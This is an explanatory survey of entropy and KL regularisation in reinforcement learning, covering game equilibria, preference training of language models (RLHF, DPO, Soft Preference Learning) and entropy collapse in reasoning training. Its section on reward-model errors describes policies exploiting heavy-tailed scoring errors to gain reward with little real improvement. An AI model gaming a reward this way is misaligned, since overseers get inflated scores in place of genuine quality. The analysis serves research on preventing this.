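Munchausen DQN's derivation shows that it implicitly contains both terms, but its win rate fell from 8% to 2% during training. It stores its policy inside its value estimates, and KLENT failed in a similar way when its policy and values had to share one output. Having both terms in the objective is therefore not enough. The program may also need to learn its policy separately, though Munchausen DQN differs from KLENT in other ways. KLENT also estimates values by blending its own predictions with final results, and it was weaker when it used only one of the two, particularly in Go and Hex.

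### The price of a fixed entropy weight

A quantal response equilibrium includes deliberate mistakes, which an opponent can exploit. Suppose that in matching pennies a match on heads pays the matcher 3 instead of 1. At the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads a third of the time, and the matcher wins 0.33 per round on average whatever the opponent does. With α = 1, the matcher shows heads 47% of the time at the quantal response equilibrium and wins only 0.07 on average against an opponent who always shows tails. With α = 0.1, the matcher shows heads 35% of the time and wins 0.31 against that opponent.

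In a game with one decision, neither player can gain more than α log n by switching from the quantal response equilibrium to its best reply, where n is the player's number of actions. A smaller α lowers this limit, but it also slows convergence and requires a larger β.

The problem is less serious in Go or chess, which have an optimal policy with no randomness. Ota and colleagues have the trained program play its most likely move. Its value estimates still assume some random mistakes later in the game, so that move may not be the best one. In poker, a player who always takes the most likely action is predictable, so the final policy has to choose actions at random with the right probabilities.

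Sokota and colleagues tried two ways of reaching a Nash equilibrium in small games such as simplified poker and liar's dice. One reduces α during training, for example in proportion to 1/√t after t updates. The other keeps α fixed and slowly moves the magnet towards the current policy. In their tests of the second method, they set α to 1 and β to 10, and moved the magnet 5% of the way at each update, measured in log-probabilities.

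Both versions approached a Nash equilibrium, and the moving magnet was sometimes much faster. They performed about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker-like games, but an improved version of CFR did best. Neither version has a convergence proof in this work. Nor does the simple form of magnetic mirror descent that updates each decision separately, although it converged in every game tested. The proof for games with several decisions covers a more complicated form that represents whole sequences of choices.

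The researchers also trained neural networks to play versions of tic-tac-toe and small-board Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. α fell during training while β rose, and their product stayed at 1. To estimate how exploitable each program was, they trained a new opponent against it for 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent was substantially less exploitable than PPO. PPO did not reliably improve with more training.

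### Replacing the reference in stages

Regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD) keeps the reference fixed until the players' policies converge, then replaces it with their current policy and starts again. Holeček and Lisý describe it as provably reaching a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet stays exploitable. The guarantee applies to an idealised version with exact updates.

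In matching pennies with α = 0 and β = 1, replacing the reference after every update multiplies the players' distance from a nearby equilibrium by 1.41, so they move away from it. If they solve the whole regularised game before each replacement, every stage multiplies that distance by 0.71, so they move closer. This is because a single update responds to the opponent's old policy, whereas by the end of a full stage each player is responding to the policy the other actually plays.

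The better guarantee does not always produce a better program. Holeček and Lisý trained both methods on two larger games, then trained opponents to exploit the resulting programs. In Goofspiel, a bidding game played here with 13 cards, the opponents could gain a total of at least 0.36 against RNaD and 0.73 against magnetic mirror descent. In a small version of Battleship, the figures were 1.16 and 1.02, a difference within the variation between training runs. Magnetic mirror descent converged faster in the smaller games. Both approaches have also worked at a much larger scale in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Holeček and Lisý credit RNaD with human-level play in Stratego and magnetic mirror descent with superhuman play.

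### Keeping a human reference

In games that involve cooperation, an equilibrium may be of little use with human partners. Suppose two walkers meet on a narrow path, and each scores 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 otherwise. People keep right 90% of the time. An agent that learns by playing copies of itself could settle on keeping left, which always scores 1 with a copy but averages only about 0.10 with people.

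A fixed KL penalty towards human behaviour can prevent this. Suppose the agent starts by keeping left and has no entropy bonus. It stays on the left with a penalty weight of 0.1, but a weight of 0.2 moves it to keeping right 99.9% of the time, which earns about 0.90 with people. With a very large weight, it copies people exactly, including their mistakes, and earns 0.82. A moderate penalty therefore makes the agent a better partner than a weak or very strong one.

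Diplomacy poses this problem on a larger scale. Its seven players all move at once, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply to the full game. In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL, which plans its moves with a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. piKL uses this policy much as magnetic mirror descent uses its magnet. Sokota and colleagues say that piKL was meant to predict human moves more accurately than imitation alone, and that it succeeded.

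Jacob and colleagues also prove that piKL converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game when each player makes a single decision. Their proof allows for random variation in the payoffs that players observe, which the proof for magnetic mirror descent does not. But it guarantees only that the average of all the policies used so far converges, and at a slower rate.

Anton Bakhtin and colleagues later used a human reference policy in both training and planning for Diplomacy without negotiation. Ota and colleagues include that program among those that reached strong performance by building in knowledge of a specific game. KLENT starts from random networks and uses no human games, so nothing in its objective favours human conventions. That matters little in Go, where the aim is to beat the opponent, but a Diplomacy player also has to anticipate what its allies will do.

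## How do the weights shape a language model trained on human preferences?

Developers usually collect human preferences by asking people to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives higher scores to the kinds of reply people prefer. In RLHF, the language model is trained to earn high scores while a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same optimal policy but needs no separate reward model. It uses the formula for the optimal policy to write the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to people's choices.

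Both methods tend to make a model's replies more alike. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the same name and family relationship. They blame the KL penalty and propose a larger entropy weight. But a larger entropy weight also flattens the reference, which is used partly to guard against mistakes in the reward model.

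### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply y′ is

1 / (1 + exp[r(y′) − r(y)])

If a fraction p of people prefer y, the best-fitting rewards therefore differ by log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this difference into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]^w × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/T)

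With only a KL penalty, w is 1 and T is β. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply y to the alternative, the reference policy produces the two equally often, and β is 0.1. Training raises the 4 to 1 odds among people to the power 1/β, which is 10, so the model's odds are about a million to one and it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100.

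The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's answer. In the last column, the reference policy favours the minority's answer by nine to one.

| α | β | 55/45 split | 80/20 split | 80/20 split, reference against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 88% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0 | 1 | 55% | 80% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 55% | 80% | 76% |

When T is 1 and the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. A KL penalty alone can achieve this with β = 1, but the reference's biases then carry over to the model in full. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, those biases have little effect.

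Proportional representation holds for individual replies but not for the views they express. Suppose the majority's view can be worded in one way and the minority's in ten, each wording earns the same reward as the view it expresses, and the reference policy gives each view half the probability. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the majority's view gets 33% of the probability, because the entropy bonus counts every wording as a separate option, as in the red-bus/blue-bus problem.

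It is also not always desirable. Raters disagree with one another 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the comparison dataset Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, and much of this disagreement is probably noise. Where people agree on what makes a good reply but sometimes misjudge a reply, amplifying the majority corrects their mistakes.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so it is odd to blame it for a lack of variety. Without the penalty, the objective in the first row of the table would contain only reward, and the model would always give the majority's answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument more generally, tracing the collapse to the maximisation of average reward and treating the KL penalty as merely counteracting it. Slocum and colleagues identify a narrower fault,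 which is that a single number, β, sets both how sharply the model responds to reward and how closely it follows the reference.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that how many kinds of answer a model covers depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on how differences in reward compare with differences in reference probability. Many researchers expect the reverse KL to settle on one kind of answer and the forward KL to cover them all, but they find that this does not hold reliably once a reward is involved.

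The 80/20 example bears them out, with a qualification. If the penalty is βKL(π_ref‖π), setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π*(y) = βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1 and an even reference, the majority's answer gets 96.5%. That is still a heavy concentration, and at β = 0.01 it rises to 99.6%. But the minority's answer keeps 3.5% at β = 0.1, against 0.0001% under the reverse penalty, so the direction matters a good deal for rare answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected it as a remedy when a program can check the answers.

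Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every reply the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. By that standard, a model that gives a minority answer a probability of 0.0001% has not collapsed.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method, MARA, that changes the rewards. Two replies are equally likely under the KL-regularised optimum when r + β log π_ref is the same for both. MARA therefore picks a good reply with high probability under the reference and raises the rewards of the other good replies until their sums match. In the mathematics question with β = 0.5, diagrams would need an extra reward of 0.5 × log 5 = 0.80 to be as likely as algebra. This removes the reference's preferences among good replies but keeps its other preferences, whereas an entropy bonus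 weakens all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. The method requires a way to tell which replies are good.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues' own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(y) = T log π(y) − β log π_ref(y) + T log Z

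Z is the same for both replies in a comparison, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. Substituting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a pair in which people preferred y to y′:

−log σ(T log[π(y)/π(y′)] − β log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With α = 0, T equals β and this is the ordinary DPO loss, so the change to the code is one coefficient. Slocum and colleagues describe their settings by the ratio T/β, which is 1/w.

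They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, keeping β at 0.1 and varying α from 0 to 1. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 replies and measured how far apart the replies lay in an embedding space, how much they disagreed logically, and how much their content differed. A second language model judged the last two. They plotted each of these measures of variety against three measures of quality: win rate on a chatbot benchmark, score under a separately trained reward model, and likelihood under the reference.

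In all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. Adding samplers that cut off unlikely tokens, such as min-p, made the comparison closer, and Soft Preference Learning then did better in six of the nine. Quality fell as α grew. The best results were between plain DPO and full proportional representation.

In another test, the model replied 32 times to each of 60 statements from a political questionnaire. At α = 0.1 its stances varied more than under plain DPO. They varied about as much as under DPO at a sampling temperature of 1.4, but that temperature damaged the text. The test measures the spread of opinions, but not whether it matches that of any actual population.

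### Many attempts at hard problems

Varied answers also help when a model can try a problem many times and a separate check can identify a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues trained another version of Mistral-7B on a broader set of comparisons and gave it 128 attempts at each of 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They called a problem hard if an existing Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it. The table shows the share of hard problems solved at least once, with β = 0.1 throughout.

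| Attempts | DPO | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 38.0% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 32.9% |
| 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |

With α = 0.01, the model ended 10 percentage points above DPO and 4 points above DPO with a higher sampling temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. With α = 0.02, it did worse than DPO at every number of attempts. On hard problems from MATH, a more difficult dataset, α = 0.02 did best, solving 31.9%, compared with 29.2% for α = 0.01 and 28.0% for DPO. The best weight therefore seems to depend on the problems, but there were so few problems that some of these differences may be due to chance.

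The entropy bonus made single attempts less accurate. On easy GSM8K problems, DPO was right on the first try 34% of the time, compared with 24% for the model with α = 0.01. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO was still ahead after 128 attempts, by 85% to 81%.

The gain on hard problems comes from making repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Raising q from 0.5% to 1% lifts the chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts from 47% to 72%. Cutting q from 34% to 24% on an easy problem barely changes that chance, because 128 attempts will almost certainly solve it either way, but a user who wants only one reply sees the full 10-point drop.

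Soft Preference Learning's advantage over ordinary sampling methods is less certain. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both DPO and Soft Preference Learning, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

### Confidence in multiple-choice answers

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Amplification should harm calibration because it turns mild preferences into near-certainties. Slocum and colleagues tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA and MMLU, using the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D.

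DPO left the model worse calibrated than it had been before preference training. Raising α reduced the calibration error, which soon fell below its level before preference training, while accuracy stayed similar to DPO's. Slightly positive values of α improved both accuracy and calibration over DPO. However, each answer here is a single token, so applying temperature to the whole reply is the same as applying it to each token. Slocum and colleagues say that ordinary temperature scaling works well in this case, so better calibration alone is a weak reason to retrain a model.

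### Sharpening the model instead

Omura and colleagues made the same change to the DPO loss, call the method H-DPO, and recommend a negative α. They argue that people usually sample from language models at temperatures below 1, and that building the sharpness into the training objective is better than adding it afterwards.

They also trained a version of Mistral-7B, using a published recipe with β = 0.01. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

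| α | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| −0.0005 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| −0.001 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| −0.002 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

A slightly negative α did better than DPO on all four tests, but the gains are small. GSM8K scores varied between runs by about two points, nearly as much as the improvement. The coding gain at α = −0.0005 is clearer because coding scores varied by less than half a point.

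At a fixed sampling temperature, a negative α reduced variety, as the theory predicts. But these sharper models also tolerated higher sampling temperatures, and on MMLU-Pro they gave more varied answers than DPO at the same accuracy. They also did better overall with repeated attempts on GSM8K. On coding problems, the difference was negligible with many attempts, and beyond 100 attempts a positive α of 0.001 did better. Omura and colleagues suggest that variety helps on coding problems because they usually have several valid solutions.

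These results conflict less with those of Slocum and colleagues than the two teams' opposite advice suggests. Omura and colleagues scored GSM8K as a whole. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the sharper model also did better on easy and medium problems, and the positive α helped only on hard problems after many attempts. The two teams also used values of β that differ by a factor of ten.

To choose the sign of α with little compute, Omura and colleagues suggest training a model with plain DPO and then varying the sampling temperature. If results improve at temperatures below 1, a negative α is worth trying, and if they get worse, a positive α may help.

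### Entropy under a quality constraint

Another way to pose the problem is to fix the quality and ask for as much variety as possible. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, maximise H(π) on two conditions: the average reward must be at least as high as that of the RLHF policy, and the KL divergence must be no greater. The RLHF policy meets both conditions, so the solution has at least as much entropy. Attaching a multiplier to each condition gives

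H(π) + λ₁E[r] − λ₂KL(π‖π_ref)

Dividing by λ₁ gives the usual objective, with α = 1/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁. The constraints therefore produce the same family of policies and give a principled way to choose the weights. In their experiments, however, Pan and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, at α = 0.004 and β = 0.01, instead of solving for the values that satisfy the constraints, so the guarantee about quality doesn't automatically apply to the trained models.

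Pan and colleagues also tested preference training with an entropy bonus but no reference (α = 0.004, β = 0). They trained four models, with one to eight billion parameters, on preference data and used GPT-4o to judge the quality of their replies to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Both versions gave more varied replies than the KL-only baseline on every model, and they report no loss of quality. Dropping the reference also saves memory, because a second model doesn't have to stay loaded during training.

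Soft Preference Learning was less reliable in these experiments. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model it gave the least varied replies of any method, and on two of the four models its quality fell below that of the untrained model. Its loss is algebraically identical to the loss for the version with both terms, so the difference in results must come from the weights or other training settings. This suggests that the method is sensitive to them.

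The success of the entropy-only version does not show that a reference is unnecessary, because the models probably stayed close to where they started. Training began from models that already followed instructions and made a single pass through the data with a low learning rate. Even without a KL penalty, preference training can keep a model near its starting point if it stops early enough.

### When the reward model is wrong

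*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, whose scores are most trustworthy for replies like those it was trained on. The paper then examines when the penalty can limit this damage. Let the score be U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a reply and X is the error.

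How well the KL penalty limits the exploitation of reward errors depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the reference produces an error greater than t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy produces such errors with probability 1/t but otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by at least about 1, while the KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that for heavy-tailed errors the score can be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small divergence. A policy can therefore gain a great deal of reward with almost no KL penalty, even though its replies are on average no better than the reference's.

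If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t) instead, the same strategy gives a divergence of 0.94 at t = 100 and almost 1 at t = 10,000, so the penalty no longer vanishes. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

Independence between scoring errors and quality is a strong assumption. If the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre replies, selecting ever higher scores yields mediocre replies whose errors inflate their scores. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality fell as training moved the model further from its starting point.

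To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models. With the larger one, Starling 7B, they also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although those for random sequences under Starling were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling scores too highly. A policy that wrote the best one found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, with a KL divergence of 13.4. These models therefore seem safe from the extreme failure. However, light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and a stronger search might find worse sequences.

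An entropy bonus gives no protection against heavy tails either. A policy that behaves like the reference 99% of the time keeps at least 99% of the reference's entropy, so the bonus barely changes. Capping the reward prevents the failure, but it can distort the goal in tasks where rare, very large outcomes matter, such as trading shares.

### Does flattening the reference make errors worse?

For more ordinary errors, the two weights have different effects. Suppose the reward model overrates a bad reply that the reference policy produces a million times less often than an ordinary good one. The table shows how often the optimal policy chooses the bad reply over the good one.

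| α | β | Score too high by 1 | Score too high by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 13% | 96% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 2% |

Here "too high by 1" means that the bad reply scores 1 more than the good one. Adding 0.1 to β makes the bad reply much rarer in both columns. Adding 0.1 to α moves the odds towards even, which makes the bad reply slightly rarer if it was already more likely than the good one, and more common if it was less likely. If the designer trusts the reference, increasing β protects better than increasing α.

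The case against flattening is stronger when gibberish strings far outnumber sensible replies. Suppose a reference can write 10⁴⁰ sensible replies, all equally likely, and 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of gibberish with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ each. The total probability of gibberish is then 10⁻²⁰⁰. Raising every probability to the power 0.5 gives the sensible replies a total weight of 10²⁰ and the gibberish 10¹⁰⁰. With α = β = 0.1, the sensible replies would need to score 37 points more than the gibberish to remain more likely overall. A reward model that has never seen such text can't be relied on to score it that much lower. If w is above about 0.64, gibberish stays negligible even when the reward doesn't penalise it.

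There are also good reasons to flatten. A higher total temperature makes the policy less sensitive to every score, including the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues point out that keeping the reference does harm when it gives bad replies a high probability. Flattening may also produce good replies that the reference rarely generates.

Flattening seems to do less harm in the experiments than the gibberish calculation predicts. Slocum and colleagues' model still wrote readable text at α = β = 0.1, and even far beyond. One explanation is that their loss compares only the replies in the dataset. It never rewards the model for spreading probability over strings that nobody wrote, so training can stop far from the optimum that the formula describes. RLHF would offer less protection, because the model samples its own replies and the reward model scores them. The quality tests also used other models as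 judges, and none of them measured how true quality changes as an entropy-regularised policy is trained for longer on a flawed reward.

### When entropy stays constant and images look the same

High entropy doesn't guarantee variety that a person would notice. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied image generators trained on human preferences. These generators turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step the network outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the program adds random noise whose size, the curve's width, follows a fixed schedule. A bell curve's entropy depends only on its width, so the policy's entropy is the same whatever the network learns.

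A model's results can lose most of their variety even when the entropy of each step stays exactly the same. In a two-step example on a number line, the first step draws a number with a standard deviation of 1, and the second adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network leaves the first number unchanged, the results have a standard deviation of about 1. If it learns to move every number to zero before the second step, they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

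Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.dev, a text-to-image model, and tried several regularisers. The quality column averages six automatic scores, rescaled so that the original model scores 0. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, as measured by a vision network.

| Training | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Reward only | 0.69 | 0.54 |
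| With a KL penalty | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| With perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost diversity and removed more than half of the gain in quality. The ordinary entropy bonus recovered none of the lost diversity. Perceptual entropy, the paper's alternative, measures the spread of images after a vision network has converted them into features such as content and style. In the rows above, the same network also supplied the training reward, which might have inflated the quality scores, but an independent network gave similar results.

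Language models have no fixed noise schedule, so their entropy falls when they settle on a single reply. But entropy also depends on wording, so it can be high even when the replies all mean the same thing. A model that expresses one opinion in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a model that expresses ten equally likely opinions in one wording each. Pan and colleagues therefore scored vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately when they compared their models.

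## Does an entropy bonus help language models learn to reason?

A plain entropy bonus has given small and unreliable gains when training language models to solve mathematics problems. It can stop a model from settling on one way of answering, but it also makes unsuitable words more likely, and a single unsuitable word can ruin a long solution. Methods that encourage variety only among plausible choices, or that limit the updates that reduce variety, have done better.

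These models usually train on verifiable rewards. A program checks each reply, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running code against a test suite, and typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward arrives only at the end, so the training method has to assign credit to individual tokens.

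The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a variant of PPO. It draws several replies to the same problem. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, which is the reply's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two replies out of eight are correct, their tokens get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that always gives the same reply therefore stops learning. Standard GRPO has a KL penalty towards the starting model but no entropy bonus.

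### Entropy collapse and test scores

Researchers usually report entropy as an average per token. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The model's entropy started at about 0.25, which is the entropy of a choice between two words with odds of 93 to 7. It fell sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

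Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between entropy H and test score R:

R = b − a exp(H)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The score rises as entropy falls, to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Constants fitted to the first 36 updates predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

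The formula makes those two percentages similar because exp(H) is almost a straight line when H is small. A model that starts at an entropy of 0.3 and loses 73% of it gets 76% of the gain the formula allows.

A close fit does not show that losing entropy causes the improvement. A model that learns to answer correctly also becomes more certain of its answers, so both changes could result from learning. Methods that keep more entropy can reach higher scores, so the ceiling is not fixed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that scores can rise without a loss of entropy and treats entropy as an unreliable guide to performance, but it finds that models whose entropy collapses further are worse calibrated.

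### Why entropy falls

If an update changes the softmax score of token a by a small amount Δ(a), the token's probability changes by π(a) times the difference between Δ(a) and its average. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δ(a))

The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens get the larger increases. With the natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts each update for its effect on the probabilities, Δ(a) is the learning rate η times the advantage A(a). *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) states the result for this case:

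change in H ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Ordinary gradients multiply the advantage by π(a) as well, which gives the version in *CE-GPPO* (2025).

The covariance can be positive or negative. In the mathematics question, where the model starts out guessing 70% of the time, it is −0.27, so entropy rises at first as the model learns to guess less. If guessing were the only behaviour rewarded, the covariance would be +0.27 and entropy would fall at the same rate.

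Entropy therefore falls when training reinforces choices the model already favours. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the more likely choices were usually also better. *Taming Extreme Tokens* tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the covariance.

In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb for single tokens. Raising a token's probability usually lowers entropy if the token's surprise, −log π, is below the current entropy, and usually raises it otherwise. They also cite a bound by Han Shen that the gradient of the reward is at most twice the entropy, so a policy whose entropy has collapsed can learn little from the reward.

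### Limiting the updates that reduce entropy

Cui and colleagues also tried two standard remedies, an ordinary entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the starting model, but according to Ericsson neither was effective. They then developed two methods that act only on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov skips the update for a small share of these tokens. KL-Cov still updates them but adds a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

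The table gives average scores over seven sets of mathematics problems, calculated from the results in *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in the documentation for the training library verl. "Wider clipping" is an alternative from the DAPO training system, described below.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with wider clipping | 39.8 | 46.5 |
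| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

(The averages printed in the guide differ from these by up to 1.3 points and rank KL-Cov first for both models.) The gains were largest for the bigger model on the hardest problems. KL-Cov raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 21.8 to 36.8. Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on one of the seven tests, AMC, for both models, although the guide describes improvements on every test. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high.

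### How a large vocabulary weakens the bonus

An entropy bonus that works for a robot with a few actions may fail for a language model, which chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. Only a few of those tokens make sense at each step.

Suppose that at every step there are 100,000 unsuitable tokens, and the reference gives each one a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Their total probability is 10⁻⁵, so a 10,000-token solution has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. An entropy bonus with a ninth of the weight of the KL penalty lowers the reference exponent w from 1 to 0.9. This raises the probability of each unsuitable token to about 10⁻⁹ and their total to about 10⁻⁴, so the chance that the solution contains at least one rises to 63%.

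These figures describe the flattened reference without the effect of the reward. If one unsuitable token always turns a reward of 1 into 0, and the total temperature is 0.1, the reward cuts the odds of that token by a factor of about 22,000, which more than cancels the increase from flattening. But this holds at the optimum, which training may not reach. The model almost never samples any given unsuitable token, so training provides almost no direct evidence that the token is bad, whereas the entropy bonus depends on the probability of every token.

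Many experiments also leave out the KL penalty, so only the reward opposes the bonus's pull towards choosing tokens uniformly. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 however long the solution is, but the bonus adds up over the tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and α = 0.001, the maximum bonus is 0.38 over 32 tokens and 98 over 8,192. The bonus normally stays far below these limits in training, but it can outweigh the reward more easily when replies are longer.

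*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the limit on reply length changes the effect of an entropy bonus, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty. On MATH, small entropy weights (0.001 and 0.0001) helped when replies could have up to 512 tokens, but every weight tested made the model worse when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. In Countdown, a puzzle where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 cut accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to almost zero, with a limit of 512.

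Huang and colleagues attribute this pattern to unsuitable tokens that accumulate over a long reply. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that longer replies earn a larger bonus. Counting the unsuitable tokens in the replies would help to tell which is right.

### Encouraging variety among plausible tokens

Huang and colleagues propose trust region entropy (TRE), which leaves unlikely tokens out of the entropy bonus. At each step, it keeps a set of plausible tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards the entropy of that smaller distribution. One version keeps the two most likely tokens. The other keeps the smallest set with a total probability of at least 99%, so it gives no bonus when the model is almost certain of one token.

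They compared the methods on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over eight replies per problem.

| Training | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Bonus on all tokens | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
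| TRE, two likeliest tokens | 58.3 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| TRE, top 99% | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

The gains on MATH are only about a point, and KL-Cov scores nearly the same as TRE on the smaller model. The comparison also changes the strength of the bonus, not just the choice of tokens. TRE multiplies its bonus to match the scale of the whole vocabulary, so the effective weight in the two-token version is about 17 times the printed weight of 0.001.

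Another test better supports leaving out unlikely tokens. On Countdown, the smaller model's score fell from 66.3 to 65.0 when Huang and colleagues widened the set from two tokens to ten, and from 67.0 to 65.7 when they raised the threshold from 99% to 99.9%. But a very narrow set can also cause problems. During training, the two-token version's average probability for its most likely token dropped to about 67%, probably because it rewarded a second choice even where only one token was right. In the 99% version, this probability recovered to about 90%.

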